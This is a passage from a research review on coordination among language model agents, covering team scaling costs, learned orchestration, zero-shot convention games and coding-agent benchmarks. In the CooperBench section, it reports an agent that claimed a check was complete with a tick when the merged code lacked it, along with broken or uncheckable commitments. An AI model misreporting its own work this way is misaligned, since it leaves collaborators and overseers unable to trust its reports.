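where n is the number of agents. Doubling a large team would therefore more than triple the turns. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If ten agents had to share a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, each turn would get about 31 tokens, barely enough for a sentence, compared with 667 for the single agent. The formula comes from small teams that talk a great deal, so it shouldn't be applied to something like a 1,000-agent team working on a proof, where most agents need not talk to most others.

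Kim and colleagues measured error amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused during a run. Relative to a single agent at 1, it was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. Failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Error amplification did not help to predict success once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account.

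They intended to give every design the same budget by capping total iterations and matching reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per trial. Single agents and hybrid teams had similar success rates, but the single agents had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The hybrid teams must therefore have used several times as many tokens, so the match cannot have covered all tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the match as approximate.

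Under the rule in *PACE*, a team has no benefit if a single agent does at least as well with no more resources. A benefit is established only if the team beats a single agent that had at least as many resources. The losses in Minecraft therefore stand, because the teams did worse despite using more resources. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis is less certain, since some of it may come from the extra tokens.

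### A second threshold, in the other direction

Kim and colleagues find that a team brings diminishing returns once a single agent already succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This threshold differs from Dochkina's, which is how strong a model must be before its agents can choose their own roles. If both are right, the models best able to organise themselves will often gain least from having teammates.

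The 45% comes from a statistical model of all 260 results, in which the effect of a larger team, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

0.040 − 0.236 × b.

Here b is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the first number is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155), and that alone could put the point of zero effect anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

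The second number is also less certain than it looks. Kim and colleagues corrected for having only six task sets and, separately, for the number of effects they tested. After either correction, the 0.236 was suggestive at best. The term that survived both was the single agent's score by itself, which shows only that teams tend to succeed where single agents succeed. It doesn't show whether teams help less when the single agent is good, although Kim and colleagues count it as confirmation of the threshold.

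The better evidence for the 45% rule is that it was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. The averages in the table fit the rule less well. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and centralised teams gained almost nothing on web search, where a single agent succeeded only 31.8% of the time.

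The full statistical model explains 37.3% of the variation in results not used to fit it, or 41.3% with a measure of ability based on agent tasks. A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36.0%. The sixteen other terms in the full model, including measures of overhead, errors and overlap between agents, add 1.3 percentage points. The full model is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores, and it correctly identified the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. It is therefore a reasonable guide for tasks like these six, but it predicted success rates poorly on a task set not used to fit it.

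### Between a lead agent and free agents

These experiments give agents either full freedom or none, but a designer can also give them part of it. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a scale of freedom from 0 to 1 in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*. At 0, a lead agent plans the whole job, picks the workers and reviews their results. At 1, the agents decide for themselves whether to do a piece of work, split it or pass it on. Between these extremes, a coordinator breaks the job into pieces and randomly assigns each one to either the lead agent's team or the self-directed agents. The pieces are small up to 0.5 and larger above it. For example, the self-directed agents receive about half of the small pieces at 0.25 and about half of the larger ones at 0.75.

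Peng and colleagues tested fifteen points on this scale with the same model and the same five agents. In five of six cases, some intermediate point had a higher average accuracy than both extremes. This is weak evidence for a compromise, because thirteen of the fifteen points were intermediate. If the setting made no difference, chance alone would put the best score on an intermediate point in about 5.2 of six cases. The more useful finding is that the best point varied with the task and that some tasks had no clear best point. Small pieces also gave more consistent results from run to run.

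The best arrangement may also change during a task. To test one form of adaptability, Dochkina removed agents from teams of 32 or replaced the model behind a quarter of the agents, and quality recovered within one round. On an index of resilience, a system with fixed roles scored 0.844, while one that gave subtasks to the agents with the most relevant skills scored 0.959. The second system differed in that it could reassign work, though its agents did not choose their own roles.

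Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, present a system called MACA that makes such decisions at every step. It starts with a fixed pool of agents, such as a solver, a checker and a parser, and works as follows:

1. It compares the task and the token budget with a description of each agent, and drops the agents that seem irrelevant.
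2. A small neural network, trained on earlier runs that ended in a correct answer, estimates how useful it would be for each agent to hand over to each other agent on this kind of task. The result is a map of likely hand-offs.
3. A separate decision-maker reads the work so far and chooses the next agent, or stops. It cannot choose hand-offs that the map rules out. In training, it earned a reward for correct answers and lost some for using tokens or straying from the map.

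On a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, MACA averaged 68.6% over six sets of programming, mathematics and general questions. This was 8.42 percentage points above the average of three other adaptive systems, and MACA used 43.19% fewer tokens. The closest system, Puppeteer, which also chooses the next agent step by step, averaged 66.5%, only about 2 points below MACA. The 8.42-point lead also depends on an odd result from another system, MaAS, which scored 43.8% on a set of science questions where the model without a team scored 83.1%.

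A vote among five answers from a single agent averaged 59.4% and used about 1,700 tokens per question, compared with about 2,000 for MACA. The few extra tokens are unlikely to explain the 9-point gap. But MACA had learned from earlier runs which hand-offs lead to correct answers, and plain voting involves no such training.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of MACA and tested it on two of the sets. Without the learned decision-maker, accuracy fell by about 2 points and token use rose by 19%. Removing either the relevance filter or the map of hand-offs lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and removing both lowered it by more than 14. On the science questions, the version with neither scored 72.4%, compared with 83.1% for the bare model, and the versions with only one of them scored slightly below the bare model. Together, the filter and the map contributed far more to accuracy than the learned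 decision-maker, which mainly reduced token use.

MACA's agents have less autonomy than Dochkina's Sequential agents, because they choose neither their role nor whether to take part. The system is still more adaptable than a fixed sequence of jobs, because it can skip the checker on an easy problem and call it repeatedly on a hard one. But its designers chose the pool of agents and wrote their role descriptions by hand. If a task needs a kind of work that none of them covers, MACA cannot add the role, whereas a Sequential agent can take it on.

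## A shared goal without an agreed convention

Dochkina's Sequential agents can take on missing work because each one reads what the others have finished. Agents without that view have to guess what their partners will do. They can't work this out from a shared goal alone, because often several ways of acting would work equally well, provided everyone picks the same one. Such a way of acting is a convention, like driving on the left or on the right. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash may still crash if each keeps to the side that seems natural.

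### One reward, separate observations

Researchers describe such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. A Dec-POMDP has four main parts:

- There are M agents and a set of possible states of the world.
- Each agent i has its own set of actions. The agents' choices at one step form a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_M), which changes the state s into a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a).
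- Each agent i receives its own observation z_i, which may leave out most of the state.
- All the agents receive the same reward, R(s, a).

A policy π_i gives the probability of each of agent i's actions, based only on what that agent has seen and done so far. The agents want to maximise their expected total reward,

J(π_1, …, π_M) = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … + γ^H R_H],

where H is the last step and γ, a number from 0 to 1, gives later rewards less weight.

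No agent can gain while another loses, because all agents share one reward. Coordination is still difficult because J depends on the combination of policies. Two pairs of policies may each earn the highest possible reward, while a pair made of one policy from each earns the lowest.

### Cat and Dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a game called Cat and Dog. Two players, Alice and Bob, share a score and are separated by a wall. Alice sees an animal, randomly chosen to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which lowers the score by 5, or end the game, which raises it by 1. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can guess or decline to guess. A correct guess adds 10, a wrong one subtracts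 10, and declining adds 0.5.

| Alice | Bob | Shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals with the light | Guesses, using the same convention | 10 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Ends the game | | 1 |
| Signals with the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses, using the opposite convention | −10 |

The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and nothing in the game favours either. If Bob reads the signal as Alice intended with probability q, and always guesses, signalling is worth

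10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

If Bob is equally likely to use either convention, q is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0 on average. Removing the wall is worth 5 whichever convention he uses. Signalling is better only if q is above 0.75, so Alice needs to be quite sure of Bob's convention before she relies on the light.

An agent that practises only with itself will instead learn to leave the wall in place. It earns 10 points with either convention, so removing the wall looks like a waste of 5 points, and nothing in its experience shows that its convention is arbitrary.

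Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing agents that work with partners they have never met. Independent developers build the agents, which then play together without practising or talking beforehand. The developers may agree on a general design method, but not on anything specific to the game. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed one such method, other-play, for agents trained by trial and error. It makes an agent treat interchangeable options alike, so the agent cannot prefer "light means cat" to the opposite convention.

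### Playing with oneself and with others

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of language model agent. A text agent reads the rules and its own observations and chooses one action at a time. A code agent writes, in advance, a program that can play either role. The prompts told the agents that their partner would be built independently and that they should aim for a high score with such partners.

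The table shows average scores for code agents built on five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Game | One program plays both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

In Cat and Dog, programs by different models did about as well as expected by chance. The middle column is less reliable because it is based on three pairs of programs per model. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always agreed with each other, while Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.5, which means they mostly used opposite conventions.

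In the tunnel game, two agents start at opposite ends and must swap places, but the middle has room for only one. They lose a point for every turn they take. One program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the agent heading right give way, while one by GPT-5.2 gave that agent priority. Each rule works if both agents follow it. If the agents follow different rules, either both wait or both try to enter. The game imitates a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each pausing to let the other through.

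Hayler and colleagues also paired text agents with copies of themselves in nine games, using GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They report high failure rates in seven of the nine. In Cat and Dog, Grok failed 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 9%. Their standard for a high failure rate is strict, since the seven include the ten-round signalling game, where Grok failed only 4% of the time and averaged 95.8 points out of 100. They justify this standard by arguing that the games are simple enough that a reliable agent should almost never fail.

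In the written reasoning from one failed game of Cat and Dog, each agent gave a sensible-looking argument for a different convention. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention. It then decided that an action usually stands for the first option, the cat, and chose to signal because 10 was better than 5. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light is a kind of warning and so must mean a dog. It didn't consider declining to guess.

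### Bigger models, longer reasoning and copies

Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times to see what it tended to do. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is much larger, and Grok 4.1 Fast both turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not use it to identify the animal.

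More reasoning had mixed effects. The table shows how often three stronger models removed the wall at each setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at the low effort setting to 0.9 at the high one. Hayler and colleagues report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 each have a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend. In their interpretation, smaller models that reason for longer are more likely to conclude, wrongly, that a convention exists.

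Coordination got worse when the models were told that their partner was a copy of themselves. A model with a settled idea of what the light means could have used this information to signal safely and earn 10, but the models became more confident that they shared a convention when they still had none. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. The two small models that had played safely now removed the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog, and they guessed more often as Bob.

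This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that many identical agents chose the same name for a branch, because those agents were all answering the same question. Alice has to turn an animal into a signal, while Bob has to turn a signal into an animal, and one model may answer the two questions inconsistently.

These failures look like poor theory of mind. An Alice who considered how her signal looked to Bob would see that he couldn't decode it. Hayler and colleagues caution that the game cannot distinguish this weakness from a simpler failure to notice that nobody has agreed on a convention. The agents' aversion to the penalty of 5 also pushed them towards the light.

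### When words supply the convention

The names of the options strongly affected how language models played these games, even though the names had no effect on the rewards. Replacing "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light made GPT models remove the wall more often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it at once for 1 point.

Code agents often relied on alphabetical order, which depends on the language, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* (cat) comes after *Hund* (dog) in German. Even in English, some programs paired the cat with the light on, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with the light off.

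Shared habits of this kind can still be useful. In a card game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before responding. In one version, two opposite signalling conventions both earn 10, and a safe option earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5, beating the safe option, because most of them matched A with card 1 and C with card 2 without having agreed to do so. In the game's original version, only matching C with card 1 and A with card 2 always earns 10. The average fell to 6.5 because some programs chose that matching for its rewards, while others followed alphabetical order.

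So the coin toss is too pessimistic a model of partners trained on similar text. In a game with the same rewards as Cat and Dog, an agent can rely on a habit if at least three in four partners share it. But the models seemed unable to tell a habit their partner shared from one they had just made up themselves.

Text agents did better when the meaning of a hint narrowed down the answer. In the Hint-Guess game, one player must indicate a card in the other's hand by showing a card of its own. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the target is 2B, the hinter should show 3C, because the guesser can work out that a hinter who meant 1A would have shown 1A. In three kinds of situation, including this one, four models always gave the hint a person would give. In a harder fourth kind, they did so 94% of the time. They can therefore reason about a partner's view in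 some cases, which makes their failure in Cat and Dog more striking. Code agents did poorly even in Hint-Guess, because they invented numbering schemes that no partner would guess.

### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version tells the agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To test for this, the agent checks whether a different, equivalent signalling convention could replace the one in its plan, and whether two players in the same position could swap the roles the plan gives them.

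In Cat and Dog, agents given the text earned exactly 5 points in all 80 games, which covered four models in every combination of roles. Agents without it averaged 3.3. Worked examples from three other games raised that average to 4.3, but with five games per pairing, the increase could be chance.

The effect on other games was uneven. The table shows average scores for text agents paired with a copy of themselves, with the failure rate in brackets.

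| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without and with the text | GPT-5.2, without and with the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 (53%), 5.0 (0%) | 4.5 (9%), 5.0 (0%) |
| Ten-round signalling | 95.8 (4%), 50.0 (0%) | 82.7 (16%), 50.0 (0%) |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 7.4 (23%), 8.2 (5%) | 8.9 (10%), 7.6 (18%) |
| Tiny Hanabi, two conventions | 7.8 (21%), 7.8 (3%) | 7.9 (20%), 7.2 (13%) |
| Brittle bridge | −149.7 (14%), −15.9 (30%) | −13.0 (10%), −13.7 (10%) |

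In the ten-round game, the players can form a convention as they go, since Bob can find out after the first round what Alice's signal meant. For a harder version, Gemini 3 Pro planned for Bob to take 0.5 points for declining to guess in round one, learn the code, and then earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Agents with the text spent points to reveal the answer in every round and earned 50. Grok gave up almost half its points to remove a 4% risk of failure.

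Two agents must cross the brittle bridge, which collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points, if both stay on it for more than one turn. With the text, Grok's average loss fell from about 150 points to 16, but its agents more often stood waiting for each other. This deadlock and a collapse count equally toward the failure rate, so the score is a better measure of the text's effect here.

Code agents benefited less. When different models played Cat and Dog together, the average score rose from −0.5 to 4.5, but in most other games the text did not close the gap between agents' scores with themselves and with others. It also did not improve text agents' scores in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

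Because one handwritten text cannot suit every game, Hayler and colleagues also had a program search for a better one. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, such as a new or reworded principle, and the program kept versions that helped Grok's code agents in Cat and Dog and on the brittle bridge. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It tells agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. Grok also did better with it than with the handwritten text when playing as a text agent, a role the search had not used. The gains were modest for programs written by different models.

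A shared text works somewhat like a fixed rule, since developers adopt it before the agents meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws forbid particular actions in particular states, so a program can check whether a robot obeys. The shared text instead forbids a kind of reasoning, and each agent must judge for itself whether its plan is forbidden. It therefore leaves agents more autonomy than the social laws do but gives a weaker guarantee.

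Agents would earn more in a particular game with a rule written for it. If the developers agreed that "light on" means "cat", their agents would earn 10 in Cat and Dog, twice what they earn with the general text. But that agreement would be useless in the tunnel, and developers can't write one for every situation their agents might meet. With the general text, agents earn less in familiar situations but adapt better to new partners and new games.

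The text can help even if only one agent adopts it. If only Alice follows it, she removes the wall and the pair earns 5. If only Bob follows it, he doesn't guess at her signal and the pair earns 0.5, which is poor but better than risking a loss of 10. In the tunnel, one careful agent is not enough, because somebody still has to go first.

### Written beliefs in a search for bombs

Researchers have studied whether language model agents can reason about their teammates since the first GPT-4 models. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) had three agents search five rooms for five bombs. Defusing a bomb meant cutting up to three coloured wires in the right order, and each agent had cutters for only two of the three colours. Each agent could see the contents of its own room and where its teammates were, but had to learn everything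 else from messages.

GPT-4 teams defused every bomb in an average of 28.3 rounds, close to the limit of 30. Li and colleagues then told each agent to write down its beliefs, such as which rooms it had explored and what order a bomb required, and to update them every round. The average fell to 12.3 rounds. A team trained on the game for 45 million steps needed 11, and a central planner with full information needed 6.

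The agents also answered questions about one another as they played. With the record, they were right about what a teammate knew 80% of the time, up from 60% without it. Their accuracy about what a teammate believed the answering agent knew rose only from 64% to 69%.

The records may have made the teams faster mainly by serving as a memory, rather than by improving theory of mind. They contained what the agent knew about the rooms and bombs, not what it thought its teammates believed, and without them the agent could remember only the last two rounds. Keeping a record also halved the share of impossible moves, such as walking to a room with no connecting door. Each version had only three trials, though the gap of 16 rounds is large compared with the variation between trials.

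Some mistakes spread through messages. An agent might announce that it was going to a room it couldn't reach, and its teammates would then believe it had seen what was inside. Coding agents make a similar error when they misjudge what a partner has done.

### Finding out what teammates can do

The survey's "model-based" strategies require an agent to predict its teammates, which includes learning how good they are. An agent that always asks the same teammate for help will never discover that another is better. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with a simple delegation task. An agent sent out 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, choosing between two peers for each. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the agent saw only each peer's record so far. The agent's prompt included a reminder that a peer with few attempts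 might deserve another try.

In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, often the wrong one. Early results are a poor guide to which peer is more accurate. After one question each, there is a 20% chance that B has been right and A wrong, and a 50% chance that both have been right or both wrong.

A standard method for such choices, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty. It picks the peer with the highest value of

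success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of questions so far and n is the number that peer has answered. Suppose A has answered 5 of 8 questions correctly and B 1 of 2. A scores 0.63 + 0.54 = 1.16 and B scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the next question goes to B even though A's record is better. B's bonus shrinks as it answers more questions.

With peers this similar, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Sending all 50 questions to B loses five correct answers on average. But Qwen often stayed with A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time.

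Choi and colleagues then tested whether Qwen did not know the method or could not do the arithmetic, using peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen ended up favouring the worse peer in 50% of runs. Giving it the formula lowered this to 23%. When a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to choose, the rate fell to zero, the same as using the formula without a language model. Even with the formula, then, Qwen could not reliably calculate the scores itself.

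In larger tests, several agents answered questions over a series of rounds. In each round, every agent chose one peer and read its answer before revising its own. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, ten copies of Qwen each held one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant. On GPQA (graduate science) and Math500 (mathematics), the agents were GPT-5 and three much smaller models. The table shows the agents' average accuracy after the last round, during the phase when they were still learning about one another.

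| How agents choose a peer | HotpotQA | GPQA | Math500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent decides, with a prompt to explore | 22.6% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| At random | 27.3% | 47.5% | 56.1% |
| Always the same neighbour | 27.0% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| An algorithm, MACE | 31.3% | 54.0% | 64.5% |

Agents that chose for themselves did worse than random choice on two of the three sets. On HotpotQA, this was partly because the passages were reassigned with every question, so a peer's past record was little help in predicting whether it had the relevant passage. MACE uses the same information as the agents, including how much a peer's last answer differs from the agent's own, and adds a bonus for uncertainty like the one in the formula.

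On GPQA, GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 rounds. GPT-5 was the strongest agent and had no better peer to find, so this failure is less serious than it looks. GPT-5 finished at 65.7%, compared with 66.7% under MACE and 70.7% with random choice. MACE's higher average came from the weaker models, which had much more to gain from choosing a good peer.

MACE uses a fixed rule to choose whom each agent works with, instead of letting the agents decide. While learning, it needs the correct answers to measure whether reading a peer's output helped, and many real tasks don't provide them. What it learned carried over to some extent to a new and harder set of questions. With its settings frozen and no further answers supplied, MACE reached 18.2%, compared with 16.2% for random choice and 12.3% for agents that chose for themselves.

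## Two coding agents in one codebase

Unlike the players in Cat and Dog, coding agents can usually talk to each other, so in principle they could settle every detail before they start. *CooperBench* tests whether they do. It gives two agents of equal rank, about the smallest realistic team, different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible, so a good pair can deliver both.

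The test has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. For each version of a library, programmers wrote a pool of features that touch the same code, along with tests for each feature. Every pair of features in a pool makes one task, so a pool of six gives 15. To make sure every task was possible, they also wrote one solution per pool that contains all its features and passes all the tests. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but in 77% of tasks the programmers' separate solutions to the two features conflict.

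Each agent works in its own copy of the codebase and sees only the description of its own feature. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's prompt at the next step. The agents are told that their work will be merged and that they should give exact line numbers when they discuss edits. Once both have finished, a program merges their work. If the changes conflict, it first tries keeping both agents' lines, and if that fails, it tries a small language model trained to resolve such conflicts. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the single-agent baseline, one agent implements both features.

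| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of agents using the two best models succeeded about a quarter of the time, a little over half as often as a single agent. But single agents also failed on most tasks, so some of the pairs' failures must be due to the difficulty of the coding. A later version of *CooperBench* separately examines tasks where each agent can build its own feature alone, and pairs using the best models still failed on roughly half of these.

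### What the messages achieved

Messages made almost no difference to the final score. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits. After an ordinary merge, 20.4% of GPT-5 pairs passed with messages and 13.9% without. But when the merge program kept both agents' lines wherever they conflicted, both figures rose to about 26.7%. Some agents had spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and much of the benefit came from avoiding conflicts that a simple program could resolve.

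### One merge, from instructions to failure

One failed task comes from Jinja, a program that fills templates such as web pages with data. Its `groupby` filter sorts a list into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It had to be off by default, to match Jinja's sorting filter. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same few lines, the parameter list at the top of the function.

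1. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and that both parameters would go in together.
2. Agent 2 replied that it would wait for Agent 1 to finish those lines.
3. Agent 1 told Agent 2 to insert `reverse` immediately after `case_sensitive`.
4. Agent 2 could not see Agent 1's copy. To avoid a conflict, it wrote both parameters into its own copy, and reported that the list now contained `case_sensitive=True`.
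5. Agent 1 did not object. Its own copy had `case_sensitive` set to `False` and no `reverse`.

Agent 1 seems to have believed that its partner only had to add one parameter to an existing list. Agent 2 seems to have believed it knew what its partner's line contained. It guessed `True`, a natural choice because that value would leave the filter working as before. Copying the line was also reasonable, since a merge program can usually combine identical additions, but the copy had to be exact.

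If Agent 2's code matched its report, every mechanical merge of the two lists fails. Keeping Agent 1's version loses `reverse`. Keeping Agent 2's version puts "CA" and "ca" in separate groups by default, which breaks Agent 1's feature. Keeping both puts `case_sensitive` in the list twice, and Python rejects a function with two parameters of the same name.

The agents had exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages without discussing the default value. They had in effect invented a locking rule for lines of code, with the same weakness as the locks in the shop example. *CooperBench* points out that one message containing the exact line, `case_sensitive: bool = False`, would have prevented the failure.

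### Silence, broken promises and wrong expectations

The researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 21, an agent had a wrong expectation of its partner and disregarded work the partner had announced. In 16, an agent broke a commitment or made one its partner could not check. In the other 13, communication failed, for instance because an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

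In a typical broken commitment, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104. It later reported the work complete, with a tick beside the item, but the merged program did not contain the check.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the research, describes a case of wrong expectations. Agent A was adding a pattern that recognises GUIDs, a kind of identification code. It warned Agent B that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. B answered that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. B's version left out the curly braces that A's required, and the merge kept B's version, so A's tests failed. Stanford HAI comments that a human colleague would be unlikely to do this, because it would damage trust. But B may have had the same idea as Agent 2 in the Jinja task, and copied its partner's code in the hope of a clean merge.

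The division into causes is a matter of judgement. A language model labelled the visible symptoms in all the failed runs, most often duplicated work (33%) and incompatible designs (30%). Broken promises made up only 3.7% and claims the partner couldn't check 4.3%, far below the 32% that the human readers attributed to commitment. The readers were looking for underlying causes and used a broader definition, so both results can be right, but the exact shares aren't reliable.

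### Two users who haven't spoken

Agents in *CooperBench* at least know that they have a partner. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, study two developers who each ask their own agent for a change to the same program, without telling each other. The developers want different things, but unlike rival users, both would be content with a program that does both. Their requests can interact in three ways:

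- Non-interacting requests affect separate parts of the program, and an ordinary merge is enough.
- Complementary requests depend on a shared interface. If one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, the changes merge cleanly and the program still doesn't work. Which of the two they use is often an arbitrary convention.
- Contradictory requests lead each agent to change the same code in a way that doesn't fit the other's change. The name is a little misleading, because a solution that satisfies both requests does exist.

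In one example of contradictory changes, two requests affect the function that Ansible, a tool for managing computers, uses to check whether text is a valid variable name. One request requires new rules for valid names, so the agent rewrites the body of the function. The other asks for an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`, so the agent adds the option to the old body. Each version passes its own tests, but merging them produces a conflict.

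The benchmark has 85 contradictory and 70 complementary tasks. For each task, Mediratta and colleagues took one request from an existing set of programming tasks and either wrote a second themselves or had GPT-5.6 Sol write it. They kept a contradictory task only if a solution to each request worked alone, automatically merging the two solutions failed, and a joint solution passed all the tests. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle hard interactions, not how often such interactions arise.

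Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Three open models, each run in two different agent programs, attempted all the tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which the final program met both requests; for the open models, this is an average. Agents working in parallel could not see each other's changes.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
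| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, told that a partner exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

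Knowing that they had a partner helped agents little on contradictory tasks. Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 16% to 26%, but that is a difference of five tasks and could be chance. Messages produced small gains for the open models, which were reliable when all six configurations were taken together, but they cost more. On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 agents with checkpoints used 1.63 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as a single agent, compared with 1.17 times for agents unaware of each other. Ordinary messages worked best when each Opus 4.8 agent had its own inbox at the checkpoints, which raised success to 32% and 77% but cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent on contradictory tasks.

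Working in turn was much more effective. The second agent started from the program the first had left, and together they used about as many tokens as two unaware agents working in parallel. But as in Dochkina's Sequential teams, each agent has to wait for the one before it, which would be impractical with hundreds of agents on one repository.

### Splitting the work or splitting the knowledge

A pair of agents might do badly because its members can't code well enough, because dividing a job in itself makes it harder, or because neither member knows what the other needs. The experiments distinguish between these explanations fairly well.

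Poor coding explains little of the gap on contradictory tasks. When Mediratta and colleagues let each parallel Opus 4.8 agent run the tests for its own request, each agent's half passed those tests 98% of the time, but the merged program satisfied both requests only 38% of the time. A single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%.

Dividing the work also seems to lower Opus 4.8's scores only slightly, as long as one agent knows both requests. In another setup, a lead agent received both requests and had to delegate each to a separate helper. Opus 4.8 scored 58% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones in this setup, neither significantly different from the single agent's score. The open models' scores fell more, from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones, so delegation itself makes the tasks harder for them.

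The later version of *CooperBench* reports that, under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks and agents solved three. It concludes that the overhead of splitting work is not the root cause of the agents' failures. The result shows that a pair can overcome the split, but measuring how much the split lowers people's performance would also require the score of a single developer doing both features.

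Telling each parallel agent its partner's request helped most, raising Opus 4.8's score on contradictory tasks to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. But each agent was also told that a merge would follow and that both requests must hold afterwards, and it could wait up to 90 seconds for a message. With ordinary messages, an agent was assigned only its own request and learned only that someone was working on "a related requirement". In Tran and colleagues' notation, each agent had its own objective, o_i, but not the shared one, O_collab. The improvement may therefore come from the shared goal as much as from knowing the partner's request.

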